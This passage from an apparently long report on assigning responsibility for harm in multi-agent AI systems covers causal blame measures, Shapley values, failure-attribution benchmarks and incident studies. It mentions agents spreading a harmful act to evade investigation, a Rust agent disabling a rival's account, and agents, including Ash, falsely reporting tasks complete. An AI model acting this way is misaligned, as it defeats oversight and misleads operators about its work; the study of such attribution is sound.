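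*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) rejects this reasoning for a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. It objects that no agent chose for the second rock to fail to hit, and holds both children equally responsible. That view is sensible when deciding whose permissions to restrict, since A and B were both going to delete the file. But an incident report should also record which of them actually deleted it.

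Message logs may not show which commands contributed to a harm. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) simulated pairs of robot accidents with identical message records. In one accident of each pair, two commands took effect, and either alone would have caused the harm. In the other, a lockout stopped the second command. Any method that reads only the messages must give the same verdict on both accidents, so it is wrong about one of them. A log needs to record what each command did as well as who sent it.

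The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes. In the first version of the order, the investigator could model the failure as "A's figure is wrong or B's summary is wrong". The investigator could also model it as "A's figure is wrong, or A's figure is right and B's summary is wrong", and treat everything after the "or" as a single variable. The order fails in the same circumstances under both models, but under the second, A is the only cause and B is not part of any cause. Halpern gives an equivalent example with lightning and an arsonist's match, and regards this sensitivity as an advantage because the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about.

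But if A and B belong to different companies, each company will prefer the model that clears its own agent. The trace sometimes shows which model is right. If C reads A's figure first and gives up as soon as it finds an error, B's summary never had any effect, so the second model is right. If C reads both before it acts, there is no good reason to favour A or B.

### Degrees of responsibility

Being "part of a cause" doesn't say how large a part. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a degree of responsibility,

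1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the agent's act decisive. An agent whose act is no part of any cause has degree 0.

Suppose 11 agents decide by majority vote whether to delete an archive, and all 11 vote to delete it. Five of the others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote were 6–5, each of the six in the majority would have degree 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) works out the case of a 1001–0 vote, where each voter's degree is only 1/501. In the two versions of C's order, A and B each have degree 1/2 if either error is enough to cause the failure, and degree 1 if the failure requires both.

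These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 11/6 after the unanimous vote and to 6 after the close one. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes that the number itself may have no particular meaning, but that it is useful for ranking events by how much they mattered.

Even the ranking of agents by degree of responsibility can be odd. If one voter has 1,000 votes, another has one, and voters may split their votes, the voter with one vote has degree ½. This is because the larger voter could split their votes evenly, which would make the single vote decisive. An agent that made one request could similarly score far higher than its contribution suggests.

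It is also unclear what should count as one change. An agent may need five messages to carry out one bad decision, and counting each message separately would increase k. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes measures of responsibility that an agent can't lower by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. The same study tested Halpern's definition in Goofspiel, a card game, and found that it frequently violated two properties that the researchers wanted for agents acting in sequence. Correcting these violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the largest total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. A difference between 0.3 and 0.4 in such scores is therefore weak evidence that one agent was more responsible than another.

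There is also a dispute about whether the formula still applies. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, point out that k counts variables set to values they did not actually have, which Halpern's modified definition forbids. They conclude that 1/(1 + k) doesn't apply under that definition, and report the number of facts held fixed as a separate measure. Du and Chen instead use

1 / (|X| + |W|),

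where |X| is the number of events in the cause and |W| the number held fixed. In the unanimous vote, any six votes together form a cause and nothing needs to be held fixed, so each agent again scores 1/6. Sardianos and colleagues are right about what k means, but in simple cases like this one the dispute makes no difference to the number.

All of this assumes that the investigator knows what happened. When they don't, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives the example of ten marksmen, only one of whom fires a live bullet. That marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but if nobody knows who had the bullet, each has blame 1/10. The same applies if ten agents share one account and the log shows only that the account deleted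 a file. Each agent has blame 1/10 because the investigator doesn't know which one acted, and better logging could change that to 1 or 0.

### Shapley values and the synergy residual

Someone who needs shares that add up can use the Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing a surplus fairly among the people who produced it together. Let v(S) be the amount of harm removed by correcting the agents in the set S. With n agents, agent i's share is

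φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets of the other agents. In other words, one lines the agents up in a random order, corrects them one at a time, and credits each with the harm removed at its turn. The Shapley value is the average over all orders.

When either error alone ruins C's order, correcting the first agent achieves nothing and correcting the second removes all the harm. When the failure requires both errors, correcting the first agent removes all the harm. Each agent is corrected first half the time, so each gets ½ in both cases.

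| | Either error is enough | Failure requires both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harm removed by correcting A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Harm removed by correcting B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Harm removed by correcting both | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility, each | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value, each | ½ | ½ |
| Synergy residual | 1 | −1 |

The equal shares are reasonable, since A and B did the same thing. But the Shapley values don't show that the two systems need different repairs. An operator needs to check both agents in the first system, but checking either one is enough in the second.

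The last row shows the difference. Sardianos and colleagues define the synergy residual as

ρ = [ v(all agents) − Σ v(agent i alone) ] / v(all agents).

The residual is the harm removed by suppressing all the agents together, minus the sum of the harm removed by suppressing each one alone, divided by the harm removed by suppressing them all. Suppose two agents each make an error, and the resulting failure counts as one unit of harm. If either error is enough to cause the failure, suppressing one agent alone removes no harm, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the failure requires both errors, suppressing either agent removes all the harm, so the residual is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. One reason to use this measure is that agents that expect an investigation could spread a harmful act among themselves until no single agent is decisive, which would raise the residual instead of hiding the harm.

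HANSARD is a proposed architecture with no experiments, and Sardianos and colleagues say they have not studied how the residual behaves when a system is partly redundant. A small example suggests it can be misleading in such systems. Suppose agents A, B and D all make errors, and the harm requires D's error and at least one of the other two. Correcting D alone removes all the harm, and correcting A or B alone removes none, so the residual is (1 − 1)/1 = 0. It would also be 0 if D had caused the harm entirely alone. Shapley values distinguish the two cases, assigning 2/3 to D and 1/6 each to A and B in the first, and 1 to D in the second.

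The residual also depends on the number of agents. It is −1 when the harm requires two agents and −5 in the 6–5 vote, so the values are hard to compare between teams of different sizes. Engineers also often add redundant agents so that a system keeps working when one fails. Sardianos and colleagues recognise that such a system looks just like one built to avoid blame. A residual near 1 is therefore a good reason to examine the agents together, but not evidence that they planned anything.

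They recommend reporting the Shapley values and the residual side by side. This seems right, and the residual adds little computation. For ten agents, an exact Shapley calculation needs 1,024 combinations, each replayed many times, while the residual needs only the original system, ten single suppressions and one joint suppression.

### Choosing a rule for blame

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its contributions and never falls when they rise. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to systems in which chance affects the outcome and prove that it keeps similar properties.

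Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, tested several rules for dividing blame against a longer list of conditions. They measure the total blame as the gap between the return of the agents' actual policies and the best return the team could have achieved. The Shapley value violates one of their conditions, which is that an agent should not get more blame for switching to a policy that improves the team's result while the other agents' policies stay the same.

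An invented example shows how. Agent 1 can save data in a new format or use a workaround, and agent 2 can use the old format or the new one. The team earns:

| | Agent 2 uses old format | Agent 2 uses new format |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses new format | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 uses workaround | 2 | 2 |

Agent 2 uses the old format. If agent 1 uses the new one, the team earns 0 and falls short by 10. Agent 1's Shapley share of that shortfall is 1 and agent 2's is 9. If agent 1 adopts the workaround instead, the team earns 2 and falls short by 8, but each agent's share is 4. Agent 1's blame rises from 1 to 4 even though it responded to agent 2's mistake in the best way, so an agent that learned to avoid blame under this rule would have a reason not to help.

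The Banzhaf index is similar to the Shapley value but gives every combination of the other agents equal weight. Its shares need not add up to the total, and Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that it can blame agents for more harm than there was. The votes on the archive show how far the rules diverge. Each cell gives the score of one agent that voted for deletion, followed by the sum of these scores:

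| Rule | 11–0 vote | 6–5 vote |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 / 0 | 1 / 6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 0.17 / 1.83 | 1 / 6 |
| Shapley value | 0.09 / 1 | 0.17 / 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.25 / 2.71 | 0.03 / 0.19 |

The Banzhaf index assigns each agent about eight times as much blame after the unanimous vote as after the close one, while the other three rules assign less blame after the unanimous vote. A score therefore tells the reader very little unless the report names the rule used.

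Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a rule that avoids over-blaming agents and doesn't punish them for improving, but it leaves some of the harm unassigned, which they consider acceptable. Leaving harm unassigned can go too far, since a rule that assigned no blame at all would meet every condition on their list except the one that the shares add up. They also require that an agent never get more blame merely because the investigator is unsure of the agents' policies. In their simulations, the rules that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty, so it is sensible to leave part of the harm unassigned when the evidence is poor.

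People's judgements don't settle the choice of rule either. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* reports that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) objects that the Shapley value may assign more blame to agents that contribute more to the task, which doesn't fit most people's intuitions about teamwork. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and others that compared human judgements with formal models of agents acting in sequence and found no measure that consistently matched the judgements. These findings may not conflict, because a measure could match judgements qualitatively in simple votes but poorly in longer tasks. Still, an investigator shouldn't defend a formula by claiming that it reflects how people would assign responsibility.

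### How the removal method changes the score

All of these rules need a value for v(S), and this depends on what it means to remove or correct an agent. In the original stock network, B reads A's figure. Take the runs in which both documents are wrong, 85% of which end in a failed order. The investigator can correct A's figure and keep B's wrong summary, or correct the figure and let B write a new summary:

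| | B's summary stays the same | B writes a new summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in failures from correcting A | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Reduction from correcting B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reduction from correcting both | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A's Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| B's Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The first method assigns B the larger share of the harm because it attributes B's error to B. The second uses the same rule and the same runs but assigns A the larger share, because it counts A as responsible for misleading B.

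In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such choices in teams of language-model agents. Their four benchmarks covered planning in Minecraft, office work, research in a fixed set of documents, and programming. Each team had four or five specialised agents, all running on GPT-5.4 in the main experiments. The agents worked independently, shared findings with one another, reported to an orchestrator, or both shared findings and reported to an orchestrator. The researchers computed scores from 100 tasks per benchmark and tested the resulting interventions on 200 others, with three runs of each configuration.

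They compared four ways of intervening on an agent: removing it, asking a language model to estimate what would happen without it, running it on a different model, and improving its prompt. To measure how far each method concentrates the scores on a few agents, they used an index that is 1 when all agents matter equally and 0 when only one matters. For Shapley values on the Minecraft tasks, it was:

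| Intervention | Independent | Sharing | Orchestrator | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Estimate the effect of removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Change its model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Improve its prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In teams with an orchestrator, scoring agents by removing them concentrates the scores on the orchestrator, because the team can hardly work without one. This reflects the team's structure and is little evidence of whether the orchestrator does its job well. Changing an agent's model instead keeps the orchestrator in place, and the scores then spread almost evenly. The pattern reverses in teams whose agents only share findings, where changing the model concentrates the scores most. Removal therefore doesn't always exaggerate differences between agents.

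Asking a model to imagine the removal used less than a fifth as many tokens as real removal, but was a poor substitute. On the Minecraft tasks, the estimates disagreed with the actual outcomes in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge expected the reduced team to succeed when it failed. In teams with an orchestrator, all four judge models did worse than always guessing the average success rate. GPT-5.4 was no better at this than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which did fairly well only in teams whose agents shared findings. More capable judges may eventually do better, but these results provide no evidence that they will.

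In the office tasks, two agents were redundant because they had the same role, so removing either one made almost no difference. Scores from removing one agent at a time were near zero for most of the team, and their rank correlation with Shapley values was only 0.10 to 0.50. Elsewhere, the two kinds of score usually agreed well, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the intervention, and removing one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Removing one agent at a time is therefore a reasonable first step, provided the investigator doesn't treat a score of zero as proof that an agent had no part in the outcome.

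Lu and colleagues also audited a team of simulated medical specialists. Running three of its agents on a different model raised the team's score on ethics questions by 4 percentage points without reducing its diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An agent's influence can thus be bad compared with running it on another model but good compared with removing it.

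The best method is usually the one that matches the planned repair. When the researchers wanted to know whose prompt to improve, scoring agents by the effect of a better prompt worked better than scoring them by the effect of removing the agent. Improving the top-ranked agent's prompt gave a success rate of 48.0% or 49.1%, depending on the rule, compared with 44.2% when they chose the agent by the effect of removal. These scores measure effects on the whole team's success, so they would miss harm to one agent that the others made up for.

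### Congestion

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, many agents did the same thing at once. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million job requests, or about one in 20,500. Most of the requests were probably repeated attempts to submit the same jobs, so this ratio overstates how much work was lost. Anthropic doesn't report a run with one agent removed, so the effect of any single agent is unknown.

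Agents can cause harm together even when no single agent is decisive. Suppose ten agents each send 30 requests per second to a queue that stops working above 100 requests per second. Removing one agent still leaves 270 requests per second, so the queue stays blocked. It recovers only when seven agents are removed. Each agent's but-for effect is 0, its degree of responsibility is 1/7, and its Shapley value is 1/10. The synergy residual is 1.

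This result depends on the queue failing all at once. Suppose instead that the harm is proportional to the number of requests above 100 per second. Removing any one agent then reduces the excess from 200 to 170 and the harm by 15%, and the residual is (1 − 1.5)/1 = −0.5. An investigator should therefore find out how the queue's performance declines with load before concluding that nobody in particular was responsible.

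Replacing an agent would probably reveal even less than removing it. Similar agents tend to act alike, and Anthropic warns that this can turn an isolated problem into a system-wide one. If the replacement is another copy that would also have sent 30 requests per second, replacing any one of the ten agents changes nothing, however the queue behaves. Limiting every agent to ten requests per second would solve the problem without anyone having to assign blame.

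### Dividing the harm or reporting it whole

Congestion is the strongest case for reporting harm undivided. If no agent could have prevented the harm by acting differently, readers may take a share of 1/10 to mean that each agent did a tenth of the damage and could have undone it. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) discusses such situations, known as responsibility gaps or voids, using the example of three factories that pollute lakes. It concludes that having all three decide at the same time is probably the worst arrangement for holding individuals responsible. The same reasoning suggests that changing how agents get access to a queue would be better than dividing the blame among them. A scheduler that admitted agents one at a time, and showed each the current load, would make it much clearer whose request caused the overload.

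But a report that doesn't divide the harm can hide an agent that deserves attention. Suppose one of the ten agents sends 210 requests per second and the other nine send 10 each. The total is still 300, but removing the heavy user unblocks the queue, while removing the other nine doesn't. Every rule discussed here assigns the whole harm to the heavy user. Someone also has to pay for the lost work or decide which team repairs its agent first, and a report that blames the whole system doesn't help with either. If each of ten operators can truthfully say that their agent made no difference, none of them has much reason to change it.

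Naming a single culprit is often no better. Du and Chen ran teams of agents on school maths problems and deliberately introduced faults. By their definition, 138 of 145 failures involved both an agent that solved the problem wrongly and the agent responsible for combining the answers. The proportion is this high partly because they gave the combining agent a formal duty to combine answers correctly. When they changed the duties but not the causal facts, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. A division of harm based on duties should therefore state them, and it is fairer if the operator set them before the incident.

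The two positions are compatible if the report begins with the total harm and the effect of removing each agent alone, since people who disagree about blame can still agree on these measurements. A division is worth adding when someone has to share out costs or choose a repair, as long as the report states the rule and the method of removal. For the ten equal agents, charging in proportion to requests sent would be simpler than calculating a Shapley value and would give the same result, a tenth each. For the uneven group, it would charge the heavy user 70% and the others 3% each, although only the heavy user could have unblocked the queue. That may be a fair price for using the queue, but it would be a mistake to present it as a finding about who caused the blockage.

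## How often attribution finds the right agent

Dividing harm among agents requires knowing which agent did what, and an investigator with hundreds of long logs can't read them all. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and identify the agent responsible. In roughly 70% of failures, the best published methods identify the same agent that human experts blamed. They find the step the experts blamed in about half of short logs and a third of longer ones.

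### How experts labelled 184 failed runs

Most of this evidence comes from Who&When, a dataset introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains logs of 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions, many of which require web browsing. In 126 cases, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the question, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. These "algorithm-generated" logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs, called "hand-crafted", come from Magentic-One, a system of five agents that people designed, and have 5 to 130 steps.

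Three experts divided the logs between them. For each log, one expert named a single responsible agent, the step where it went wrong and the reason, and recorded any doubt. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They discussed those until they all agreed, and then each checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

Because only one expert labelled each log at first, the dataset doesn't show how often independent experts would agree. Two later benchmarks give some idea, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), first-round agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement on the step was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Experts therefore also find steps harder to identify than agents, and probably find long logs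 harder than short ones.

### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues define the culprit by a but-for test. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(i,t) be the run after someone corrects agent i's mistake at step t. Then

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and 0 otherwise.

Every pair with Δ = 1 is a decisive error, and the benchmark's target is the earliest one. Suppose that, in the stock network, A's figure and B's summary were both wrong and C's order failed. If correcting either one would have prevented the failure, the target is A's error because it came first.

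The labels only partly follow this definition. Nobody reran the systems, so each label is an expert's opinion about what a correction would have achieved. Under their guidelines, the experts also had to blame the agent that made the most serious mistake, even if that was not the earliest decisive mistake. They had to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake.

The definition is also flawed because it changes the actions after step t in the corrected run "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, because all the later actions are corrected too. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the later steps unfold as they would after the correction, which is closer to what a replay measures.

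### How the methods work

In the simplest method, a model receives the question and the whole log and must identify which agent made the mistake and when. Zhang and colleagues also tried a binary search, in which the model repeatedly chooses the half of the log that contains the error. In a third method, the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers wrong. Long logs are especially hard for this method. A model that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has only about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of getting through 50 sound steps without a false alarm.

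Other methods first work out which steps depended on which. EMFA, a method by Liao and colleagues, starts from the step where the failure became visible and builds a graph by tracing back the information that went into it. A model marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on, and where it was corrected. EMFA separately looks for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. The method produces at most four suspects, and the model judges whether correcting each one would have rescued the run. The graph seems to help, since step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs fell from 33% to 19% when the researchers had the model choose suspects without it and kept the final check the same.

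*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its graph from a list of small deviations. It links an earlier step to a later one only if a model judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. This rule works poorly when two errors could jointly or separately cause a bad step. If either error would have been enough, neither is necessary, and if both were required, neither is sufficient. Applied strictly, the rule leaves out both links in either case.

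*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) finds links with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. It works back from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. A judge model then reads the selected steps in detail and gets only an overview of the rest. This uses few tokens, but the judge can't choose a step that the rules left out.

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) turns each type of error into a hypothesis, for example that some agent deviated from the task's requirements. A model decides whether the log supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, and names the responsible agents only if the log supports it. The method can therefore name several agents or none, which makes it better suited to attributing harm than a method that must always name one.

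Finally, developers can train a model specifically for attribution. This takes far more labelled failures than experts could produce by hand. Qi and colleagues describe generating them automatically, either by replaying recorded runs with a step changed or by inserting a known fault. According to *MASIF* (2026), AgenTracer, an attribution model from 2025, was trained on pairs of successful and failed runs.

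### Scores on Who&When

The table gives the percentage of logs in which each method named the same agent and the same step as the experts. CHIEF is another method based on dependency graphs, and RAFFLES analyses the log in several rounds. The third column shows whether the judge knew the correct answer to the original question, which usually makes attribution easier.

| Method | Judge model | Answer known | Algorithm-generated: agent / step | Hand-crafted: agent / step |
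|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log (2025) | GPT-4o | no | 51 / 14 | 53 / 4 |
| Whole log (2026 rerun) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 67 / 40 | 62 / 3 |
| AgenTracer | its own | no | 64 / 37 | 64 / 21 |
| CHIEF, as published | – | no | 69 / 46 | 72 / 29 |
| CHIEF, rerun | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | yes | 60 / 37 | 55 / 14 |
| DCFA, rerun | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | yes | 52 / 40 | 60 / 31 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | no | 67 / 50 | 74 / 33 |
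| EMFA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 56 / 40 | 61 / 25 |
| RAFFLES, rerun | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 65 / 48 | 62 / 36 |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | yes | 71 / 52 | 66 / 33 |

Attribution has clearly improved since 2025, but the differences between the leading methods are too small to rank them reliably. EMFA found the right step in 19 of the 58 hand-crafted logs, and CHIEF in 17. With so few logs, a score of 33% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

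The scores also depend heavily on who runs the test and which model they use. CHIEF's step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs was 29% as published, but 14% when Luo and colleagues reran it with a different model, even though their judge had access to the correct answers. EMFA did best with GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, possibly because EMFA's developers tuned their prompts and rules to it. The published figures may therefore not carry over to a new system.

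The agent scores are less impressive than they look because the teams are small. Zhang and colleagues report that random guessing names the right agent in 29% of algorithm-generated logs and 12% of hand-crafted ones. Both baselines seem too low. *POIROT* (2026) used 121 of the algorithm-generated logs, of which 23 had two agents, 89 had three and 9 had four. Guessing among the agents in each log would be right about

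(23/2 + 89/3 + 9/4) / 121 ≈ 36%

of the time. No hand-crafted log has more than five agents, so guessing should succeed at least 20% of the time there. Always naming Magentic-One's web-browsing agent would do better still, because the experts blamed it most often.

### The right agent at the wrong step

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is a coarser measure than step accuracy, since an agent may act many times in a run and a judge can name the right agent while pointing to the wrong action. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read 58 hand-crafted logs in full, it named the right agent in 36 but the right step in only two. In at least 34 logs, it therefore named the right agent but the wrong step.

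Some of these errors may be counting mistakes. In the original version of this test, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge an unnumbered log and asked for the step number. GPT-4o rarely found the exact step in the hand-crafted logs, but it came within five steps in 43% of them. An 11-step window covers only about a fifth of an average hand-crafted log, so the judge often found roughly the right part of the log.

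How much the gap matters depends on how people use the result. Although the original methods were often wrong about individual logs, each correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors across all the hand-crafted logs. They can therefore be of some use to a developer deciding which agent to improve first. But someone who wants to revoke an agent's access after a single incident needs to know what that agent did, and a judge that cites the wrong action doesn't provide that information.

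### Longer traces

Zhang and colleagues sorted the hand-crafted logs by length and found that all three of their methods did worse on longer ones. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. Some decline is inevitable because longer logs have more steps to choose from. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also attributes the decline to irrelevant material, which makes an initial error harder to tell apart from its consequences.

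Newer methods do better. Luo and colleagues tested CoLFA on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps, without giving it the correct answers. It named the right agent in 52% of traces and the exact step in 22% or 24%, depending on the model. A random guess at the step in a trace of average length would be right less than 1% of the time. CoLFA also used less than half as many tokens as a judge that read the whole trace. But the step it chose averaged about 35 steps from the labelled one, so an investigator would often still have to search a large part of the trace.

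### Planted faults and misleading scores

Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failures with planted faults. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore much more certain than if an expert had identified it afterwards. However, a planted fault can leave traces that a natural mistake would not.

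*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such marks in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. A simple word-counting classifier picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs, even though it read each step's reasoning separately and so couldn't check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found the faulty step in 59% of the runs from one of these systems.

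In that system, planting the fault also caused the agent's recorded reasoning to stop at the faulty step. Xu and Gao trained judges on these runs, which then scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the faulty step without changing the fault, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Judges without this training lost at most 9 points. The trained judges had apparently learned to look for where the reasoning ended.

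AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes planted and natural failures. A word-counting classifier beat GPT-4.1 on the planted failures, 66% to 48%, but lost on the natural ones, 20% to 55%. A high score on planted failures is therefore weak evidence that a judge can diagnose natural ones. AgenTracer's scores on Who&When are more convincing in this respect because those failures occurred naturally.

The choice of metric can mislead too. Qiao and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of guilty agents found. On Aegis-Bench, their method raised GPT-4.1's F1 for naming agents from 37% to 50%. But Xu and Gao found that accusing every agent in 600 Aegis conversations gives an F1 of 49%. That strategy names exactly the right set of agents only 1.5% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-4.1. The two teams may not have used the same conversations, but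 some of the improvement could come from accusing more agents. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less cautious in some cases.

### Rivals, joint causes and tasks that succeed

These benchmarks cover cooperating teams that failed at a shared task. The decisive-error definition depends on the task being shared because it uses a single outcome, Z, for the whole team. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the Rust agent's success could be the Go agent's failure, so there was no common Z. An investigator could define a separate outcome for each agent, but would then have to decide what counts as a mistake. The Rust agent may make no error in its own task when it disables a rival's account, so a judge trained to spot faulty reasoning could easily miss the attack.

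Choosing the earliest error can also blame the wrong agent. Suppose one agent carelessly leaves a password in a shared file, and a rival uses it to delete a third agent's work. Removing the password would have prevented the loss, so the careless agent made the decisive error. Knowing this helps prevent a repeat, but most people would want the report to name the agent that deleted the work. *CASPIAN* (2026), which studies attacks that spread through a network, uses more informative labels. It distinguishes the agent where the attack began, the first agent to pass it across a boundary, and the agent whose corrupted output the most other agents reused.

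When either of two errors would have caused the failure on its own, correcting just one doesn't prevent it, so neither counts as decisive. Any but-for test has this problem. Wang and colleagues extend the definition for DCFA by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, but in this case neither correction reduces it. If the failure required both errors, both are decisive and the earlier one is assigned all the blame. Shapley values would at least split the blame between them. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some traces in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer, which partly addresses the problem.

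Like a shared reward, the definition misses harm between teammates when the task succeeds, because Z is already 0 and no correction can count. Who&When and Who&When Pro both exclude successful runs. *MASIF* includes them, but it studies how errors arise and spread, not how much they harm another agent. There is therefore very little evidence about how well any of these methods would detect one agent harming another in a successful run.

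### False accusations

In all of these tests, the judge starts with a run that has gone wrong. A monitor watching agents at work first has to pick out the harmful runs, and most runs are probably harmless.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 traces contain harm, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful traces and 5% of the harmless ones. *CASPIAN* reports its detection rate at the same 5% false-alarm rate. The detector then flags 585 traces, of which 90 are harmful and 495 are harmless. An attribution method names one agent in each flagged trace. In the harmful traces it names the right agent 70% of the time, about as often as the best methods on Who&When. Only 63 of the 585 accusations are correct. The other 522, or 89%, either accuse an agent when no harm occurred or accuse the wrong agent when it did.

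In general, if a share p of traces is harmful, the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, and attribution is right with probability q, then

share of false accusations = 1 − qps / [ps + (1 − p)f].

With s = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the formula gives:

| Share of traces with harm | False alarms on 5% of harmless traces | False alarms on 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% |
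| 1% | 89% | 55% |
| 10% | 53% | 33% |

Attribution names the right agent 70% of the time, so 30% of accusations would be wrong even if the detector never raised a false alarm. The error rate could be higher in practice, because the 70% figure comes from cooperating teams with one labelled culprit.

Skipping the detector would be even worse. Zhang and colleagues instructed their judge to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. If that judge ran on all 10,000 traces and identified the right agent in 70 of the 100 harmful ones, 9,930 of its 10,000 attributions would be wrong.

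An operator could replay the flagged traces before acting against any agent, for instance with Causal Agent Replay. Replaying each of the 585 traces 50 times with the suspect's action changed and 50 times without the change would take 58,500 runs, or about 41 days at one minute per run, one after another. Reducing the detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave about 140 traces, which would take about ten days to replay. Meanwhile, the operator can save the evidence and limit the suspect's access to shared files, since both steps are easy to reverse if the accusation turns out to be false.

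## What investigators can conclude from real incidents

Benchmark logs come with the right answer, but investigators of a real incident have to establish for themselves what happened, what caused it and who is answerable. They can be nearly certain what happened while knowing little about the cause or who is answerable. In two of the three cases below, researchers provoked the harm themselves, which made its cause much easier to identify. In the third, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and the investigators had to work back from the harm to its cause.

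### Six agents in a laboratory

For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access to their own virtual machines, and they talked to people and to one another on Discord. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, documents eleven cases and reports that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another and that agents passed libellous claims to other agents.

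The study is good evidence that such harm can occur, because one clear case is enough to prove that. It doesn't show how often it happens, and Shapira and colleagues didn't set out to estimate failure rates. People initiated most of the agents' actions, which weakens the study as evidence of influence between agents. If two agents adopt the same bad practice, an investigator first has to check whether the same researcher suggested it to both. Comparing the study's two chat servers wouldn't help much, because any difference could be due to the model, the owner or the size of the group. One server had four agents running on Kimi K2.5, while the other had a different owner and two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6.

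In the first case, a researcher told a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to somebody else, and later asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. With the researcher's approval, it reset its email account, reported that the reset was complete, and lost access to its mail. But it hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone. Anyone who read only the chat would think the job was done. In several other cases, agents also reported success when the state of the system showed that they had not succeeded.

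The logs make it fairly clear what happened to Ash's email, but the loss had at least three causes: the researcher's request, Ash's drastic solution and the missing tool. Without any one of these, Ash would probably have kept its email.

### Planted messages at Microsoft

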